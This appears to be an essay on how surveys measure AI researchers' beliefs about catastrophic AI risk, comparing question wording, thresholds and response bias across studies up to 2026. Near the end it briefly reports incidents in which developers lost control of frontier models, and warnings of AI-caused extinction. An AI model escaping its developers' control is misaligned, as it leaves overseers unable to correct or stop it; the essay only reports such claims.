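The UCL team asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", rather than asking for the probability of a catastrophe. The researchers sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to as many as three. Existential risk (3.4%) came up less often than malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

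Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* goes too far in its headline, which continues "Our survey suggests not". A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance and is certain that AI will fill the internet with lies could reasonably write "misinformation", and the results would not show her fear of extinction. ESPAI's respondents in 2023 show this pattern, since most were worried about false information and many also saw a real risk of catastrophe.

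The 3.4% is also a narrow count, because alignment and control (4.0% of answers) and disempowerment (1.0%) had their own categories. ESPAI's extinction question 2 covers all three subjects. Between 4.0% and 8.4% of people named at least one of them, depending on how many answers the team put in more than one category. That is still a small minority, and good evidence that catastrophe wasn't uppermost in most researchers' minds in the summer of 2024.

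UCL could start a useful series by repeating the question. With the same number of answers, a rise from 3.4% to about 4.3% would exceed two standard errors. But the team would have to sort the new answers by the same rules, because classifying "losing control of AI" as existential risk instead of alignment could by itself produce a rise that large.

### Other surveys and what they asked

Discussions of expert opinion often cite two older surveys alongside ESPAI. In 2022, 36% of the language technology researchers surveyed by Julian Michael and colleagues agreed it is plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In the forecasting tournament of the same year, experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Unlike ESPAI's respondents, those experts had months to exchange arguments.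 Their median was 12% for a lesser disaster, in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, so changing only the definition of the event changed the answer fourfold.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of ESPAI's extinction question 1 to a very different group, an audience at Harvard University, before the event began. The median answer fell in the range from 40% to 60%, and the mean was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% in ESPAI 2023. The paper attributes the gap partly to the audience having chosen to attend. It also lists an added reference to "unimpeded" AI advances, the use of ranges instead of typed numbers, and more than two years of progress in AI. Mistaking this survey for a new wave of ESPAI would make the median appear to have risen about tenfold.

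The newest figure is from November 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covers a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. This is a policy preference, which people can hold for many reasons. A researcher who thinks extinction is impossible may want a slowdown to protect jobs, and one who puts the risk at 20% may oppose a slowdown because they expect a less careful country to take the lead.

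The result doesn't show a change since 2023 either, because respondents to that year's ESPAI already disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. Measuring a shift would require asking a comparable group of people one of the two questions again, in the same words.

| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Form of the answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at six AI venues, 2023 (ESPAI, extinction question 1) | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | None | A percentage | Median 5% |
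| Language-technology researchers, 2022 | Catastrophe at least as bad as nuclear war, caused by AI decisions | This century | Agree or disagree that it is plausible | 36% agree |
| AI experts in the forecasting tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | A percentage, after months of debate | Median 3% |
| Authors of AI papers, 2024 (O’Donovan and colleagues) | None given | None | Greatest worry, in their own words | 3.4% name existential risk |
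| Audience at Harvard, before the event (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*) | As in the first row, from "unimpeded" AI advances | None | A choice of ranges | Median between 40% and 60% |
| AI researchers, reported November 2026 (Sandle) | None: a policy of slowing or stopping frontier AI | – | For or against | More than half in favour |

The most comparable results in the table are those from ESPAI and the tournament, since both asked experts for a percentage. ESPAI's extinction question 3, which has a 100-year limit, is even closer to the tournament's question, and its 2023 median was also 5%. But it covers disempowerment as well as extinction and extends about two decades past 2100, so its answers should be higher. The difference between 3% and 5% is therefore not evidence that the two groups disagreed, let alone that worry rose between 2022 and 2023.

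Other recent work provides less direct evidence about whether beliefs about catastrophic risk have changed. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. They also describe a survey by Luye Bao and colleagues, who classed 41% of 2,352 AI scientists as ambivalent because they saw both high risks and high benefits. Neither result is a probability of catastrophe. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers, whom the interviewers picked partly for the diversity of their views. Picking people this way is good for collecting arguments, but the share of the 25 who hold an opinion can't be used to estimate how common it is in the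 field.

### Why "plausible" can't become a probability

The 36% figure for language-technology researchers can't be converted into a probability comparable with the tournament's 3%, because each respondent had to decide how likely an event must be to count as "plausible".

Two researchers who both put the chance of a nuclear-scale catastrophe at 3% could give opposite answers to a survey question about whether it is plausible. One might agree because 3% is far too high for something that terrible, while the other might disagree because it almost certainly won't happen.

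The same thing happens with whole groups. Suppose that five researchers give these probabilities:

0.1%, 1%, 3%, 10%, 30%

If all five count an event as plausible when they give it at least a 1% chance, 80% of them agree that this one is plausible. If their threshold is 10%, 40% agree. The median is 3% in both cases. Now suppose another five give probabilities of 0%, 0%, 0.1%, 2% and 5%, and use the 1% threshold. Again 40% agree, but the median is only 0.1%. So neither the share who agree nor the median can be worked out from the other.

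A rise in agreement would be just as ambiguous. If 50% of language-technology researchers agreed today, they might think catastrophe more probable than before, or they might be more willing to call unlikely events plausible after a few years of surprises. Improve the News' *Survey* went further in its headline, reporting that 36% of researchers "fear" a nuclear-level catastrophe, though people can find an event plausible without fearing it much.

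A 2026 survey of national security leaders has the same difficulty, more visibly. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that 61% of respondents put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for pushing to maintain US leadership in AI. Each respondent compares their own estimate of the risk with their own threshold, so that share could grow because people see more danger or because they would accept less of it.

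### The public warnings of September 2026

Anyone interpreting new results will also have to consider the events of September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, summarised his complaint as being about a failure to take in the "civilizational stakes". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that one of his posts had 24 million views by 10 September, and that staff at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI gave their own warnings.

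These statements are weaker evidence of changed beliefs than they look. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". But in 2023, 47% of the people who were asked ESPAI's extinction question 1 had already given at least 10%. Coxon wrote that senior people express fears in private that they soften for the press. If so, the change that week was partly in how many of them spoke up.

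Some people seem to have changed their views. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who had doubted that opinion could strongly affect who answers ESPAI, told readers he now sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term". Researchers who respect him may revise their own estimates, and a survey should detect any such change.

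The publicity could also change who replies. After September, many recipients will probably think of extinction even if the invitation doesn't mention risk. If 30% of researchers would give catastrophe at least a 10% chance both before and after September, but the warnings raised the selection ratio from 1.2 to 1.6, the published share would rise from 34% to 41%. The published share could also fall, if sceptics who used to ignore such surveys now want to be counted.

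Relevant events can also occur while a survey is running or after it closes. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that the evaluator METR updated a benchmark in May 2026 while the LEAP panel was still forecasting results on it. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author of the IST survey, is sure that its results would have been influenced by incidents after it closed in which developers lost control of frontier models. Surveys from 2026 therefore need exact dates, since respondents may have good reasons to answer differently in June and October.

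AI Impacts is well placed to separate changes in belief from changes in who responds, because it has answers from before the warnings. It could invite everyone who took part in 2023 or 2024 to answer again. If 40% of those who had earlier answered 10% or more took part again, but only 30% of the others did, the selection ratio among these earlier participants would be about 1.3, and AI Impacts could correct for it. Comparing the answers of people who replied both times would show how far individual researchers had moved. This wouldn't reach people who have never answered an AI Impacts survey, but it would directly measure how much opinion affects participation, which no ESPAI wave has yet done.
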